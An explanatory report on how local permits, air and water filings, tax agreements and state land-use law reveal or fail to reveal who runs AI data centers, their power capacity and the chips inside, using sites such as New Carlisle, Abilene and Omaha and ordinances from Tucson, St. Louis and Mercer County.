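# Can local permitting and state land-use rules make AI hardware deployment transparent?

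## What is an AI data center, and whose approval does it need?

An AI data center is a building or group of neighboring buildings full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these sites, counts several buildings as one data center if they are close together, share a hardware owner or an operator, and run chips specialized for AI. The 96 sites it tracks, most of them in the United States, have a combined electrical capacity greater than New York City's peak demand.

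Building an AI data center in the United States requires permission, most of which comes from cities, counties and state agencies. They collect plans and forms before they decide, and some states also require data centers by law to report on themselves. Whether these records can show the public who runs the hardware, how much of it there is and what it consumes depends first on what the building contains and which official reviews each part.

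### What the building contains

The most important hardware in an AI data center is the AI accelerator, a chip designed for AI arithmetic, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. Accelerators sit in servers together with ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment. Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the site also needs cooling equipment, which is usually too bulky to fit indoors. A substation takes in high-voltage power from the grid, and rows of diesel generators provide backup power if the grid fails. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the cooling units, generators and substation distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse in a satellite photograph, although Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside.

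The industry states the size of a site in megawatts because electricity limits how many chips it can run, and the rest of the site has to be sized to match. Floor area is a poor substitute, since newer hardware uses more power in the same space. A figure in megawatts can refer to IT power, which is the electrical capacity for the computing equipment alone, or to total facility power, which also covers cooling, lighting and other uses. The difference can be large. For a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, the developer Vantage reports 1.4 gigawatts (1,400 megawatts) of IT power, while Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) puts total facility power at about 2 gigawatts, partly because hot summers increase the need for cooling.

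Engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a facility's total energy use divided by the energy used by its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.2, a facility uses another 20 units of energy for every 100 used by the computers. Google's data centers averaged 1.09 in 2025. PUE describes energy use over a period, so Epoch AI uses a "peak PUE" for capacity, which is total facility power divided by IT power. It assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for others unless it has better evidence. On average, these sites draw perhaps 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity.

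The site with the most IT power on Epoch AI's list stands on former farmland near New Carlisle, Indiana, west of South Bend. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates its IT power at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, more than the city of San Diego draws on average. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 740 to 1,450 megawatts. Amazon owns the chips, probably its own Trainium2 design, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, uses them. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) estimates their combined capacity at 818,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's performance.

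Colossus 2, a rival site in Memphis, has less power, at about 946 megawatts, but more computing capacity, at 1.11 million H100e. By these estimates, a megawatt supports about 50% more computing in Memphis than in Indiana, so a site's power capacity gives only a rough idea of its hardware.

### The companies behind one address

Two companies fill most of the roles at New Carlisle, but elsewhere half a dozen can share a site. The landowner may be separate from the developer, which finds the site, wins the approvals and puts up the building. An operator then runs the building day to day. A tenant rents space or computing in it and may own the chips, though another party may own them instead. A cloud customer pays to use the chips over a network and may have no contract with the building's owner. Any of these parties may act through a shell company, a legal entity with little business of its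 own, which signs the documents so that the party's name doesn't appear on them.

At the flagship site of OpenAI's Stargate project in Abilene, Texas, nearly every role belongs to a different firm. Lancium's role is limited to finding the land and providing the power infrastructure, according to Robb (2025), in *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*. Crusoe is developing the site in a $15 billion joint venture with the investment firms Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure, and has announced the venture's second phase (Crusoe, 2025). Oracle has agreed to lease the site for 15 years and will rent the chips to OpenAI, according to a report in The Information that Siegler quotes.

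Correctly naming a data center's owner can still mislead, because the majority owner may not manage the site. Funds managed by Blue Owl own 80 percent of Hyperion, a campus in Louisiana, and Meta owns the other 20 percent. Bloomberg's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025) reports that Meta manages both the construction and the property. A form with a single line for the owner would list an investment fund rather than Meta.

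The New Carlisle project also used a shell company. Amazon began talks with St. Joseph County in the spring of 2023, but the name on the papers was Razor5 LLC, a Delaware company, and county officials said they had chosen not to name the firm behind it. In Indianapolis Business Journal's *Another employer exploring Indiana for major project*, the county's development director described a light industrial user that might bring a couple of thousand jobs. The county council voted 8–1 to turn almost 640 acres of farmland into an industrial district while the user was still unconfirmed, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Indiana council votes to turn agricultural land into data center campus*. It was only in April 2024, after the rezoning, that tax papers revealed an $11 billion project with 400 permanent jobs, as WVPE's *Razor5 project could total $11 billion in investment, documents say* (2024)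 reported. The governor named Amazon two weeks later, according to Indiana Public Media's *Amazon company behind $11 billion St. Joseph County project, Gov. Holcomb announces* (2024).

### Five things the public could learn

Transparency about a site like this can mean any of five things, in roughly rising order of difficulty:

1. Who is involved: the landowner, developer, operator, chip owner, tenant and cloud customer, and whoever is behind a shell company.
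2. Location and size: the parcels, the number of buildings, the planned capacity.
3. Power, water, noise and emissions: what the site takes in and gives off.
4. The type and number of chips. A duty to report these, or the electrical capacity of the computing equipment, is a hardware disclosure rule.
5. What the chips are used for: training a new model, say, or answering the questions of an existing one's users.

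Difficulty here means how much someone would have to collect and check, not how willing companies are to disclose it. A company's name takes one line on a form, yet it is often the first thing withheld. In Michigan City, Indiana, the state approved an air permit for Lavendar Fields Holdings LLC, a suspected shell company. Residents could read that the site would have 70 diesel generators, the third kind of information, but ABC57's *IDEM approves air permit request for Michigan City data center* did not identify the company behind them, which is the first kind.

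A data center's location and size are hard to hide once construction begins. Measuring its consumption requires meters, and outsiders see the readings only if the operator has a duty to report them. The chips are out of sight inside the building, and their owner can replace them without altering it. How the chips are used is even harder to observe, because it can change from one day to the next and leaves nothing for a building inspector to see. One site can run many jobs at once or serve several users, and Epoch AI finds that AI companies' deals to rent computing from cloud companies are often secret for any given site.

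### The approvals, in order

No single body approves a data center, according to the subtitle of the Utah Legislature's handout for lawmakers, *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026), and the same is true well beyond Utah. No federal statute licenses data centers as such, according to Ungovr's legal reference page *United States*; federal law applies when a data center has particular effects, such as air pollution or damage to wetlands. The usual steps are listed below, though many overlap and the details differ by state.

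| Approval | Who grants it | What the public normally sees |
|---|---|---|
| Rezoning, if the site's zoning does not allow the use | Elected city council or county board | Application, hearing and vote |
| Site plan | Planning staff or a planning board | The file, on request or online; often no hearing |
| Building permit | Local building and fire officials | The file, often online; no comment period |
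| Air permit | State or regional air agency | Application, draft permit and comment period |
| Water permits | State agency, plus the Army Corps of Engineers for many wetlands | Notice and comments for individual permits |
| Utility connection | The electric company; for some large customers, also the state utility commission | A docket if the commission reviews the deal, otherwise little |
| Certificate of occupancy | Local building official, after final inspections | A record of the approval; no comment period |

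The political decisions come early in this sequence, before the equipment. For Maryland, Rodgers Consulting's *General Data Center Development Approval Process* (2026) gives 12 to 24 months for a rezoning, 12 to 18 for a preliminary plan, 6 to 9 for the site plan and only 1 or 2 for the building permit. Elected officials have usually finished with the project by the time the developer files the final building drawings. The certificate of occupancy comes last and confirms that people may safely use the building.

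Air permit files are among the most open. In September 2026, the Indiana Department of Environmental Management invited comments on two more generators at one of the New Carlisle campuses. Its *Notice of 30-Day Period for Public Comment* (2026) directs readers to the application online and to a copy in the town library. For the other campus, the head of the agency's permits branch had already approved 234 large diesel generators of 2,750 kilowatts each (Acker, 2025, *Notice of Decision*). Amazon says its applications for the two campuses cover 911 generators in total, according to ABC57's *The Real Story*. Researchers can use such numbers to roughly estimate how many chips a campus holds. The permit itself describes generators, fuel tanks and paved roads but not chips, because the agency regulates emissions and chips produce none.

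Water-related approvals produce several sets of records. Most projects buy water from an existing supplier and need no water right of their own, but filling a wetland requires both a state certification and a federal permit. The Indiana Department of Environmental Management's *Public Notice* (2026) covers Amazon's plan to fill almost five acres of wetland at New Carlisle, and the attached drawings show two substations, one for the utility AEP and one private. Amazon had changed the plan after talks with the agency and comments at a public hearing in 2025.

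Sewage, by contrast, was covered by a contract. In *Amazon Data Services, Inc. Wastewater Service Agreement*, Klosinski (2024) told South Bend's Board of Public Works that city staff had negotiated the contract and that the board had to approve it. The cover sheet of the City of South Bend's *Wastewater Services Agreement* (2024) is marked "Amazon Confidential" and refers to a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract in which officials promise a developer that they will keep project details secret. The city still keeps the document on its public web portal.

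The grid connection is probably the approval that would tell outsiders the most about a site's size, but it is one of the hardest to see. The developer and the electric company settle it between themselves after studies of the expected load. Utah's Public Service Commission reviews certain contracts with very large customers in a public docket, but the law on those contracts doesn't require notice or a comment period for individual projects. Some sites that generate their own power may bypass the commission.

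Each agency also covers only its own subject. In its air notice, the Indiana agency tells residents that it has no authority over zoning, odor or noise and refers them to local officials. Anyone who wants complete information about New Carlisle has to gather it from the county, the city, two offices of the state agency and the Army Corps.

### When officials may say no

How much local approval reveals about a project depends heavily on the zoning code, which divides a city or county into districts and lists what each one allows. Where data centers are a by-right use, officials must approve any plan that meets the written standards. Planning staff check the plan without a vote, and the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Getting It Right* (2026) points out that in Virginia elected officials may not even hear of the project before it is approved. Officials may refuse or condition a discretionary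 permit after weighing the project. Discretionary permits include rezonings, as well as conditional use permits (also called special use permits or special exceptions), which allow a use only on stated conditions. In Virginia both typically involve published notice, hearings and a public vote. The center, an advocacy group, wants localities to stop allowing data centers by right, and Route Fifty (2025) reported that Loudoun County, which has one of the highest concentrations of data centers, had done so. Under by-right approval, staff still hold the site plan and the state still publishes the air permit, but the process gives no official with the power to refuse the project a chance to ask for information the forms don't require.

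Cities and counties get this power only from their state, through a statute called an enabling act, which also sets its limits. California's is the Planning and Zoning Law, under which, as Ungovr explains, cities and counties issue conditional use permits and rezonings. Utah has one act for municipalities and another for counties, but its Military Installation Development Authority makes the land-use decisions in its own project areas. In Virginia, some localities were unsure whether they could require a developer to model a data center's noise before building it, according to JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by the legislature's audit commission. The Code of Virginia's *Siting of data centers; site assessment* (2026) now requires a locality to obtain a noise study before it approves a rezoning or special use permit for a new site that expects to need 100 megawatts or more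 from a utility. The locality may also ask for studies of water, farmland, parks, historic sites and forest. The utility must describe the substations and transmission voltage that the site will need, but the law does not mention chips.

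## What do permit files already reveal about the chips inside?

Developers can normally get all of these approvals without stating how many chips a building will hold. Outsiders have to estimate the number from the generators and cooling towers, which engineers size to suit the computers. The 234 generators at one New Carlisle campus, for example, have a combined capacity of about 640 megawatts. Converting that figure to a chip count takes several steps, and each one adds error.

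Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced a public database of estimates for 13 American data centers, and the group now covers nearly a hundred sites. Its analysts study each site in satellite images and look for permits and company statements. They then use models to estimate the site's power capacity from the visible equipment, and the number of chips from the power capacity.

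### Finding a site and watching it grow

Most leads come from news stories, company announcements, social media and other databases. Epoch AI learned from the New York Times that Amazon was building in Mississippi. Its analysts searched images of Madison County for a large area of freshly cleared land, then recognized the buildings there because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. When the analysts can't find a site from images alone, they use AI tools to search documents, and a permit often gives the address.

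Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite are too coarse to show equipment, but they are taken often enough to date when land was cleared and roofs were built. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, recent images of that quality cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each.

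Satellite images are a useful check on what companies announce. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The federation's report found unfinished foundations in an image from earlier that month, and steelwork that was at best nearing completion in August. But ordinary satellite images don't show what is under a roof. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power use are hard to determine from images. The federation's report accepts that images can't show the chips, but defends them as a way to check construction and roughly estimate capacity. The report's author had worked on Epoch AI's database, so this endorsement is not fully independent.

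Unlike images, permits help establish who is behind a site and how many buildings will stand on land not yet cleared.

### What each kind of file adds

Air permits are usually the most useful, because backup generators burn diesel and regulators want to know how much. An air file gives at least the number of generators and the size of each. For Google's campus in northwest Omaha, the Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists 81 main backup generators at two buildings, out of 176 that the state had permitted in 2023. It gives their size as fuel burned per hour, not as electricity. Assuming the engines turn 40 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity, which is reasonable for large diesels, the 81 generators could together supply about 236 megawatts.

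Gas turbines need air permits too. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build* reports that the permits for Stargate Abilene cover 10 turbines and 62 diesel generators, and a permit summary from the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality lists five of the turbines at 34.1 megawatts each. According to The Texas Tribune, the developers used minor permits, known as permits by rule and standard permits, so even a simplified process recorded the number of turbines and generators. The permits reveal less about how the equipment will run, since they allow continuous use but Crusoe told Floodlight that the turbines are only for backup.

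Permit applications can contain more information than the permits themselves. Epoch AI has found blueprints, building counts, addresses and owners' names in applications, and the air permit application for the first two Abilene buildings includes drawings.

Building files add floor area, cost and dates. Texas registers large building projects to check access for people with disabilities, and it publishes the register online. For the third building at Abilene, the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) lists a single-story data center of 484,960 square feet, an estimated cost of $292 million, and a construction period from March 21, 2025 to March 21, 2026. The owner is Crusoe Energy Systems, the project name is "Project Plaid", and the tenant field is marked "Not Assigned". The $292 million evidently excludes the computers, since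 Epoch AI estimates that each Abilene building costs about $3.9 billion with its hardware.

Filed completion dates help analysts judge when a building starts operating, but they are only plans. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* adopts the filed date for the second building, December 24, 2025, because it fits satellite images. The filed date for the third building was too early. Three days after that date, the building looked complete but had fewer parked cars than the two operating buildings, which suggested that it was still starting up. Epoch AI estimates that full operation came about two months after the filed date.

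A third source is the tax abatement agreement, in which a local government waives property tax in return for investment. Haskell County, Texas, made one in 2026 with Haskell DC Owner, LLC, for a Crusoe project. It covers up to seven phases, at least $1 billion of investment and 50 jobs, and the company expects to finish the first phase by the end of 2031. The agreement counts servers and racks as taxable property. The county's chief appraiser must value them every year along with generators and other movable equipment, so the resulting dollar figure combines computing hardware with other property. The company can keep the servers, let its tenants own them, or divide them among several owners, so the agreement doesn't establish who will own them.

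Identifying the company behind a site can take more than one file. The Omaha air permit belongs to Westwood Solutions LLC, and its fact sheet doesn't mention Google. Gonzalez (2023), in *Google Seeks To Stretch Farther In Northwest Omaha*, found in the city's files that Westwood was acting for Google in a request to expand the site. The Omaha Daily Record reported that planning papers also gave the project's size, 1.4 million square feet, while Google's team was offering few details.

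The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's draft *Federal Operating Permit* for the Abilene site lists the facility as the "Longhorn Data Center" and the permit holder as the Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association. The association took over the permit application in June 2025, according to *Transfer of Ownership of Longhorn Data Center* (Meszaros, 2025), a letter copied to two people at Crusoe. Someone searching the state's air files for OpenAI or Oracle could easily miss the permit.

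### From cooling equipment to megawatts

Because the cooling has to match the heat from the computers, its capacity is a guide to a site's IT power. Epoch AI studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that capacity closely follows features visible from above, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space of the unit. It then uses this formula:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

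The cooling overhead exists because the cooling system also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. The system's capacity should fall between the IT power and the total facility power.

Omaha offers a rare chance to test the model, because the state's fact sheet gives the water flow through the cooling towers. There are 14 towers with two cells each, and each cell handles 5,160 gallons per minute, for a total of 144,480. By an industry convention, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts of heat. The conversion takes two steps:

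144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 megawatts

Epoch AI's model, based on the size and number of the fans, gave 210.5 megawatts, a difference of about half a percent. Epoch AI's caption for the comparison mistakenly describes one building with seven towers, while the permitted flow is for 14 towers at two buildings. The 210.5 megawatts must cover both buildings, because Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 megawatts of IT power per building, or 158 for the pair.

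Dividing 210.5 by 158 gives an implied cooling overhead of about 1.33. That is higher than the peak PUE of 1.2 that Epoch AI normally assumes for Google, so the estimate either allows for some spare cooling or uses a higher PUE at this site. The generators provide a second check, since the two buildings would need about 190 megawatts in all at a peak PUE of 1.2, and the roughly 236 megawatts of backup power would cover that with some to spare.

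A permit can also show growth before satellite images do. In July 2026 the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment proposed, in its notice *Westwood Solutions LLC*, to allow 76 more main generators and 24 more cooling towers at the site. If the new towers match the old ones, which the notice doesn't specify, they would add about 363 megawatts of cooling. In May, satellite images had shown only empty ground where Epoch AI expects the fourth and fifth buildings.

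### From megawatts to chips

The next formula divides the IT power by the power that each chip needs once its share of the surrounding equipment is included:

Chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the manufacturer's figure for one chip. The server overhead adds the ordinary processors, memory and networking in the same server. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. For servers not made by Nvidia, Epoch AI uses a combined factor of 1.74 for the two overheads, taken from the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system.

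Chips differ in speed, so chip counts are hard to compare between sites. Epoch AI therefore expresses a site's capacity in H100 equivalents (H100e). It multiplies the number of chips by the most 8-bit operations each can perform per second, then divides by the H100's rate of 1.979 × 10¹⁵.

This calculation compares two chips at a round 100 megawatts of IT power. The chip powers and speeds are illustrative assumptions, close to those of Nvidia's B200 and its older H100, and using the same 1.74 for both is a simplification.

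| | Newer chip | Older chip |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed chip power | 1.2 kW | 0.7 kW |
| Combined overhead | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| IT power needed per chip | 2.09 kW | 1.22 kW |
| Chips in 100 MW | about 47,900 | about 82,100 |
| Assumed H100e per chip | 2.53 | 1 |
| Computing capacity | about 121,000 H100e | about 82,100 H100e |

The first column is close to Epoch AI's estimate for the real buildings at Abilene. Epoch AI estimates that each has 103 megawatts of IT power and about 50,000 chips, or 127,000 H100e, which is 123,000 H100e per 100 megawatts. This agreement shows that the arithmetic is consistent, but it doesn't test the result, because Epoch AI uses much the same method.

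Epoch AI has to infer the chip model from other evidence, usually who owns the chips and when the building opened. It assumes that chips go into service about three months after their sale. A Google building that opened in early 2026, for instance, probably holds a mix of two recent generations of Google's TPU. At Abilene, the analysts also compared cooling equipment. The third and fourth buildings share the design of the first two but have slightly larger chillers, which suggested the same number of servers, each drawing slightly more power. That fits Nvidia's newer B300, so Epoch AI lists 100,800 of them for the two buildings.

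A shell company's name on a permit therefore hides a clue to the chips inside, as well as who is responsible for the site. Someone who can't connect Westwood Solutions to Google has no reason to assume TPUs, and assuming the wrong chip can make the estimate of computing capacity badly wrong even if the megawatts are right. In Omaha, for example, Epoch AI gives the first and third buildings the same 79 megawatts of IT power, but estimates 40,000 H100e in the first and 111,000 in the third, which opened about two years later. It projects roughly 400,000 H100e for the fifth in 2028, again with 79 megawatts.

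### How far off the estimates may be

Epoch AI checks its models against each other and against any figures that companies publish. For Stargate Abilene, it has six sources on power, some of which are direct reports and others outputs of the cooling and chip models. Their estimates for each building range from 139 to 190 megawatts of total facility power, and the analysts judged 147 megawatts the most trustworthy.

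The IT power figure for Abilene has since gained some support. In September 2026, Clay Magouyrk of Oracle told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, totaling 618 megawatts, or exactly 103 megawatts per building. Crusoe had already reported the same figure per building, so Oracle's statement mainly shows that the two companies agree. It is weaker evidence of what an analyst could have worked out from permits and images alone.

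Across a wider set of sites, the cooling model's estimates are 77 to 118 percent of reference values, such as estimates based on a known number of chips. Epoch AI tuned the model using those same reference values after larger initial errors, so its errors on a new site would probably be larger than this range suggests. The factor of 1.4 behind the New Carlisle range is a better guide. With that factor, if the model estimated 100 megawatts, the true figure would be between 71 and 140 megawatts about four times in five. That is enough for 34,000 to 67,000 of the newer chips in the table, without accounting for uncertainty about which chip model is installed.

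Larger mistakes happen when analysts misidentify the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they first mistook air-cooled units for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Even when analysts identify the type correctly, the specifications allow for a true cooling capacity between half and twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment, although Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large in practice. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Epoch AI's estimates for xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, against a published capacity of 300.

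The estimates also change between versions of the database. Epoch AI's overview page lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts of IT power, but its ranking lists 946. With the higher figure, Colossus 2 would replace New Carlisle as the largest site in the country.

### What the files miss

Permits reveal least about who uses the chips. Epoch AI names a chip owner for 86 of 96 sites but a user for only 71, and it marks each name as confident, likely or speculative. Google owns the chips at Omaha, but Epoch AI marks the listed user, Google DeepMind, as speculative. The user's name often comes from a company announcement, and a tenant that announces nothing may not appear in the local files.

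The files also contain little about later chip replacements, termed a "server refresh" in the Haskell County agreement. If the generators and cooling towers stay the same, the air regulator may have nothing new to review, even if computing capacity has multiplied. This alone makes a permit file a poor substitute for a register of chips.

Many sites are missing from Epoch AI's database. On December 3, 2026, Epoch estimated that the database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the sites in it are American, so some of the missing capacity is abroad. Some is in data centers under about 100 megawatts, which attract less news and can occupy ordinary commercial buildings. Together, these smaller sites could hold a significant share of the chips.

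Local governments also differ in what they put online, and some post nothing. Analysts can still track construction there with overhead imagery, but they lose most of their information about what will be built next.

Where files exist, their plans can go out of date. Microsoft paused the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene. Files can also become less informative. Crusoe's early tax filings for Goodnight, a site in the Texas Panhandle, described a $29 billion project of about 1,030 megawatts in two phases. After Crusoe agreed to sell the site to Google, amended filings added gas turbines and batteries but gave no further details of the plans, according to New Project Media's *Crusoe adds natural gas, storage to Texas Panhandle energy mix*.

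Backup generators are also becoming a less reliable measure of a site's power. Companies have often installed enough to carry the full load, but Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes far below the peak, increasingly so at the largest AI data centers. If all 10 turbines at Abilene are the size of the five with a known capacity, and each of the 62 diesel generators supplies 3 megawatts, together they would provide about 530 megawatts. Eight buildings need roughly 1,180 megawatts at Epoch AI's figure of 147 each. The campus may have little backup for its size, or the permits may cover only its early buildings, but in either case an estimate based on the generators would miss more than half of the site's power.

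## What can a city or county demand before it says yes?

Local officials could spare outsiders much of this guesswork by asking developers about power, tenants and chips. A developer has to answer only if it needs something from the local government, such as a zoning change, a water connection or permission to open the building. The local government also needs authority from its state to ask.

### The application checklist

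A city or county can most easily ask for information through the checklist of documents a developer must file. Officials can decline to process an application until it is complete. The checklist in Mercer County's *Data Center Ordinance* (2026), a North Dakota draft, has 38 items. They include the names of the owner and applicant, proof of control over the site, the layout of the buildings and any on-site power generation, the maximum electrical demand, average and peak water use, the cooling technology and any expected expansion. The table of contents also lists a section on ownership, but that section is missing from the draft.

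Checklists work for by-right projects too, because officials need information to compare a plan with the written standards. Asking for information unrelated to those standards is harder. Another North Dakota text, *Data Center Zoning Ordinance*, includes in its list any other studies the locality requires to ensure compliance with the ordinance. Officials could use that item to ask for a noise study, but they would need a standard that a chip count helps them check before they could ask for one.

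Officials also have to know that the project is a data center. The council in St. Joseph County, Indiana, rezoned the New Carlisle farmland while the user was still unconfirmed. A moratorium ordinance drafted for Madison County, Florida, would require anyone applying for a permit, a rezoning or other official action to declare in writing any intention to put a data center on the site. If an applicant hid the plan, the county could deny a pending application or take enforcement action against an existing approval. The requirement would cover building-code permits, so it would also apply to by-right projects.

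### Tucson's 90-day rule

Officials who have the information may have promised to keep it secret. Tucson, Arizona, rewrote its standard nondisclosure agreement after a dispute over Project Blue, a data center that elected officials said they had known too little about. *Pre-Approval Transparency Mechanisms*, part of a toolkit from the research and advocacy group AI Now Institute, says the city requires all data center documents to be public 90 days before any public meeting.

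According to Arizona Luminaria, a local news outlet, an NDA with the city lasts three years unless one side ends it early, and the duty of confidentiality ends at least 90 days before a public hearing on the subject. The 90-day clause doesn't require the city to publish anything. Residents may have to request the documents, and the city can claim exemptions under the public records law. A by-right project with no hearing would never trigger the clause, so its details could stay confidential for the full three years.

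Pima County, which surrounds Tucson, has a policy closer to AI Now's description. Arizona Luminaria's *Following Pima County, Tucson moves to create new policy for NDAs* (2025) reports that the county's NDAs expire 90 days before a public body decides on a project, and that the project's details and potential effects on land, water, air and communities are then fully disclosed.

### Conditions on the permit

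A conditional use permit lets officials require information for as long as a data center operates, because an owner that breaks the conditions can lose the right to use the building. St. Louis used one for a data center in the Armory project, at an old warehouse. The city's *Armory Innovation Data Center Project Conditional Use Permit Provisions* (2026) requires the operator to keep its power usage effectiveness (PUE) at or below 1.25, or 1.35 if the project reuses more than half of the existing building. Every year the operator must report the heat it releases outdoors, the heat it recovers and the peak rate of release in the hottest conditions. If the developer doesn't correct a breach, the city can revoke the occupancy permit.

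Officials can't add conditions like these to a by-right project, so some cities have ended by-right approval. AI Now Institute's *Establish Conditional Use Permits* quotes a rule from Chandler, Arizona, that bars data centers from operating "unless explicitly approved". The quoted rule doesn't require any information, but it lets the city ask questions before it approves a project. AI Now recommends the same approach for expansions of existing sites.

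Tucson made a similar change in August 2026. The City of Tucson's *Draft Redline Code Amendment Large-Scale Data Centers* covers sites that have more than 25,000 square feet of floor area or use more than 20 megawatts, and allows them only through a special plan for the area. The council must approve each one, according to Arizona Luminaria's *Tucson City Council approves regulations on large scale data centers* (2026). The draft requires applicants to document their energy supply and mix, certify that they have enough water, and file a noise study.

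### Contracts with the developer

Some information is easier to get by contract. In a community benefits agreement, a developer promises money, jobs or other benefits to a city or community group. The city or group can sue if the developer breaks the agreement. A development agreement is a contract with the local government that usually covers roads, utilities and each side's responsibilities. Mercer County's draft first provides that the county "may" enter into a development agreement, then makes the agreement a condition of the permit.

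St. Louis combined the two approaches by making a benefits agreement a condition of the Armory permit. According to *Armory Innovation Data Center Project*, the agreement goes into the property records and binds the site for the life of the property. It requires yearly reports on electricity, water and waste heat, and public disclosure of tenants except where national security prevents it. It also bans leasing to tenants who mainly mine cryptocurrency. The developer would owe $2,000 for each job below the promised number. The city's summaries list no comparable payment for failing to name a tenant, although the city could seek other remedies in court.

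A developer can also sign an agreement with a community coalition. A template agreement from the NAACP includes yearly disclosure of water and energy use. But a developer with by-right approval has little reason to sign any such contract unless it also wants a tax break, a road or a utility connection.

Tucson can require large water users to disclose their plans before it agrees to serve them. City of Tucson's *Ordinance No. 12188* (2025) applies to new customers that expect to use at least about 7.5 million gallons a month, whatever the zoning of their land. Their application, which is a public record, must state the construction phases, the approximate number and size of the buildings, the type of water use and the yearly, monthly and daily demand. If the mayor and council approve the application, it becomes a binding contract, and the customer may not exceed the stated amount by more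 than 20 percent in any year. The city can suspend service to a violator or charge a penalty of up to 20 times the price of the water, depending on the number and length of the violations.

A data center that uses little water could stay below the water ordinance's threshold. Tucson's draft zoning rules would partly close this gap by banning the use of drinking water for cooling at large data centers that the ordinance doesn't cover.

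### After construction

The certificate of occupancy is the last approval officials can withhold before a site opens. It normally confirms that a building complies with existing codes and permit conditions, so an inspector has little basis for asking for new information at that stage. A permit condition can require hardware information at that point, but a by-right project has no such condition unless a general ordinance imposes one. AI Now advises cities to check whether they can lawfully revoke a certificate after issuing it.

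Yearly reports are better suited to equipment that changes. Under Mercer County's draft, the operator would report the past year's electricity use, any expected change and any plans to expand. It would need a permit amendment to exceed the approved maximum demand, or to change the cooling technology in a way that raises maximum power or water demand. For by-right projects, a reporting duty would have to come from a general local ordinance or state law.

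Tucson's draft doesn't require a yearly report. At the August hearing, a resident, Elena Ortiz, asked for ongoing noise monitoring with public reports. The city manager told the council that the city wasn't equipped to monitor data center developers but could be, perhaps at the operators' expense.

### No question about chips

The table compares these measures with the five kinds of information that the public could learn about a site.

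| Measure | Who is involved | Location and size | Power, water, noise, emissions | Type and number of chips | Use of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tucson zoning rules, draft text | No added duty | Site and environmental report | Energy supply and mix, water supply, noise | No | No |
| Tucson water ordinance | Applicant | Phases, number and size of buildings | Water demand | No | No |
| Mercer County draft | Owner, applicant, designers | Layout, phases, expansion | Maximum and yearly power, water, noise | No, only the cooling technology | No |
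| St. Louis Armory permit and agreement | Tenants, with a security exception | Approved floor area | Yearly electricity, water and heat, peak heat, noise | No, only PUE and heat | Only a ban on mainly crypto-mining tenants |
| Madison County declaration | No | Intention to build a data center on the site | No | No | No |
| AI Now model terms | Developer, shell companies, operators, financiers | Not on the minimum list | Water, energy, noise, emissions | No | Left to separate AI laws |

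None of these texts requires a developer to state the type or number of chips. Such a rule could exist elsewhere, because these texts are a small sample. *Before Breaking Ground*, a guide from the Federation of American Scientists, covers 42 local ordinances and ten benefits agreements.

The Armory conditions come closest. Since the electricity leaves as heat, the peak heat figure should be close to the site's peak power use. If the operator reported 50 megawatts and just met the PUE limit of 1.25, the computers would be using about 40 megawatts, enough for roughly 19,000 of the newer chips in the earlier comparison or 33,000 of the older ones. This estimate is approximate because cooling takes a larger share of the power on the hottest days. Still, outsiders could work from a measured figure instead of counting fans in a satellite image.

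Mercer County's approach gives a similar estimate of power but would miss many chip replacements. Replacing the older chips in the earlier comparison with the newer ones would raise a site's computing capacity by almost half. If maximum power, cooling and floor area stayed the same, the operator wouldn't need a permit amendment and could report nothing unusual that year.

### What state law allows

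An ordinance that asked about chips would need a basis in the state's enabling act. Most of these acts follow a 1920s model from the U.S. Commerce Department that allows zoning to promote health, safety, morals or the general welfare. Questions about noise, water, traffic and diesel storage easily fit those purposes. A chip count might fit if officials used it to check heat or electrical load, but a figure in megawatts would be a more direct measure. A county that wanted the count to track national AI development would struggle to connect it to local land use.

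Courts in some states read local powers narrowly under Dillon's rule, which gives a local government only the powers that the state expressly grants, those necessarily implied by that grant, and those essential to the local government's purposes. Home rule gives a city or county broader authority over local affairs, except where state law limits it. Many states use both and often give cities more freedom than counties.

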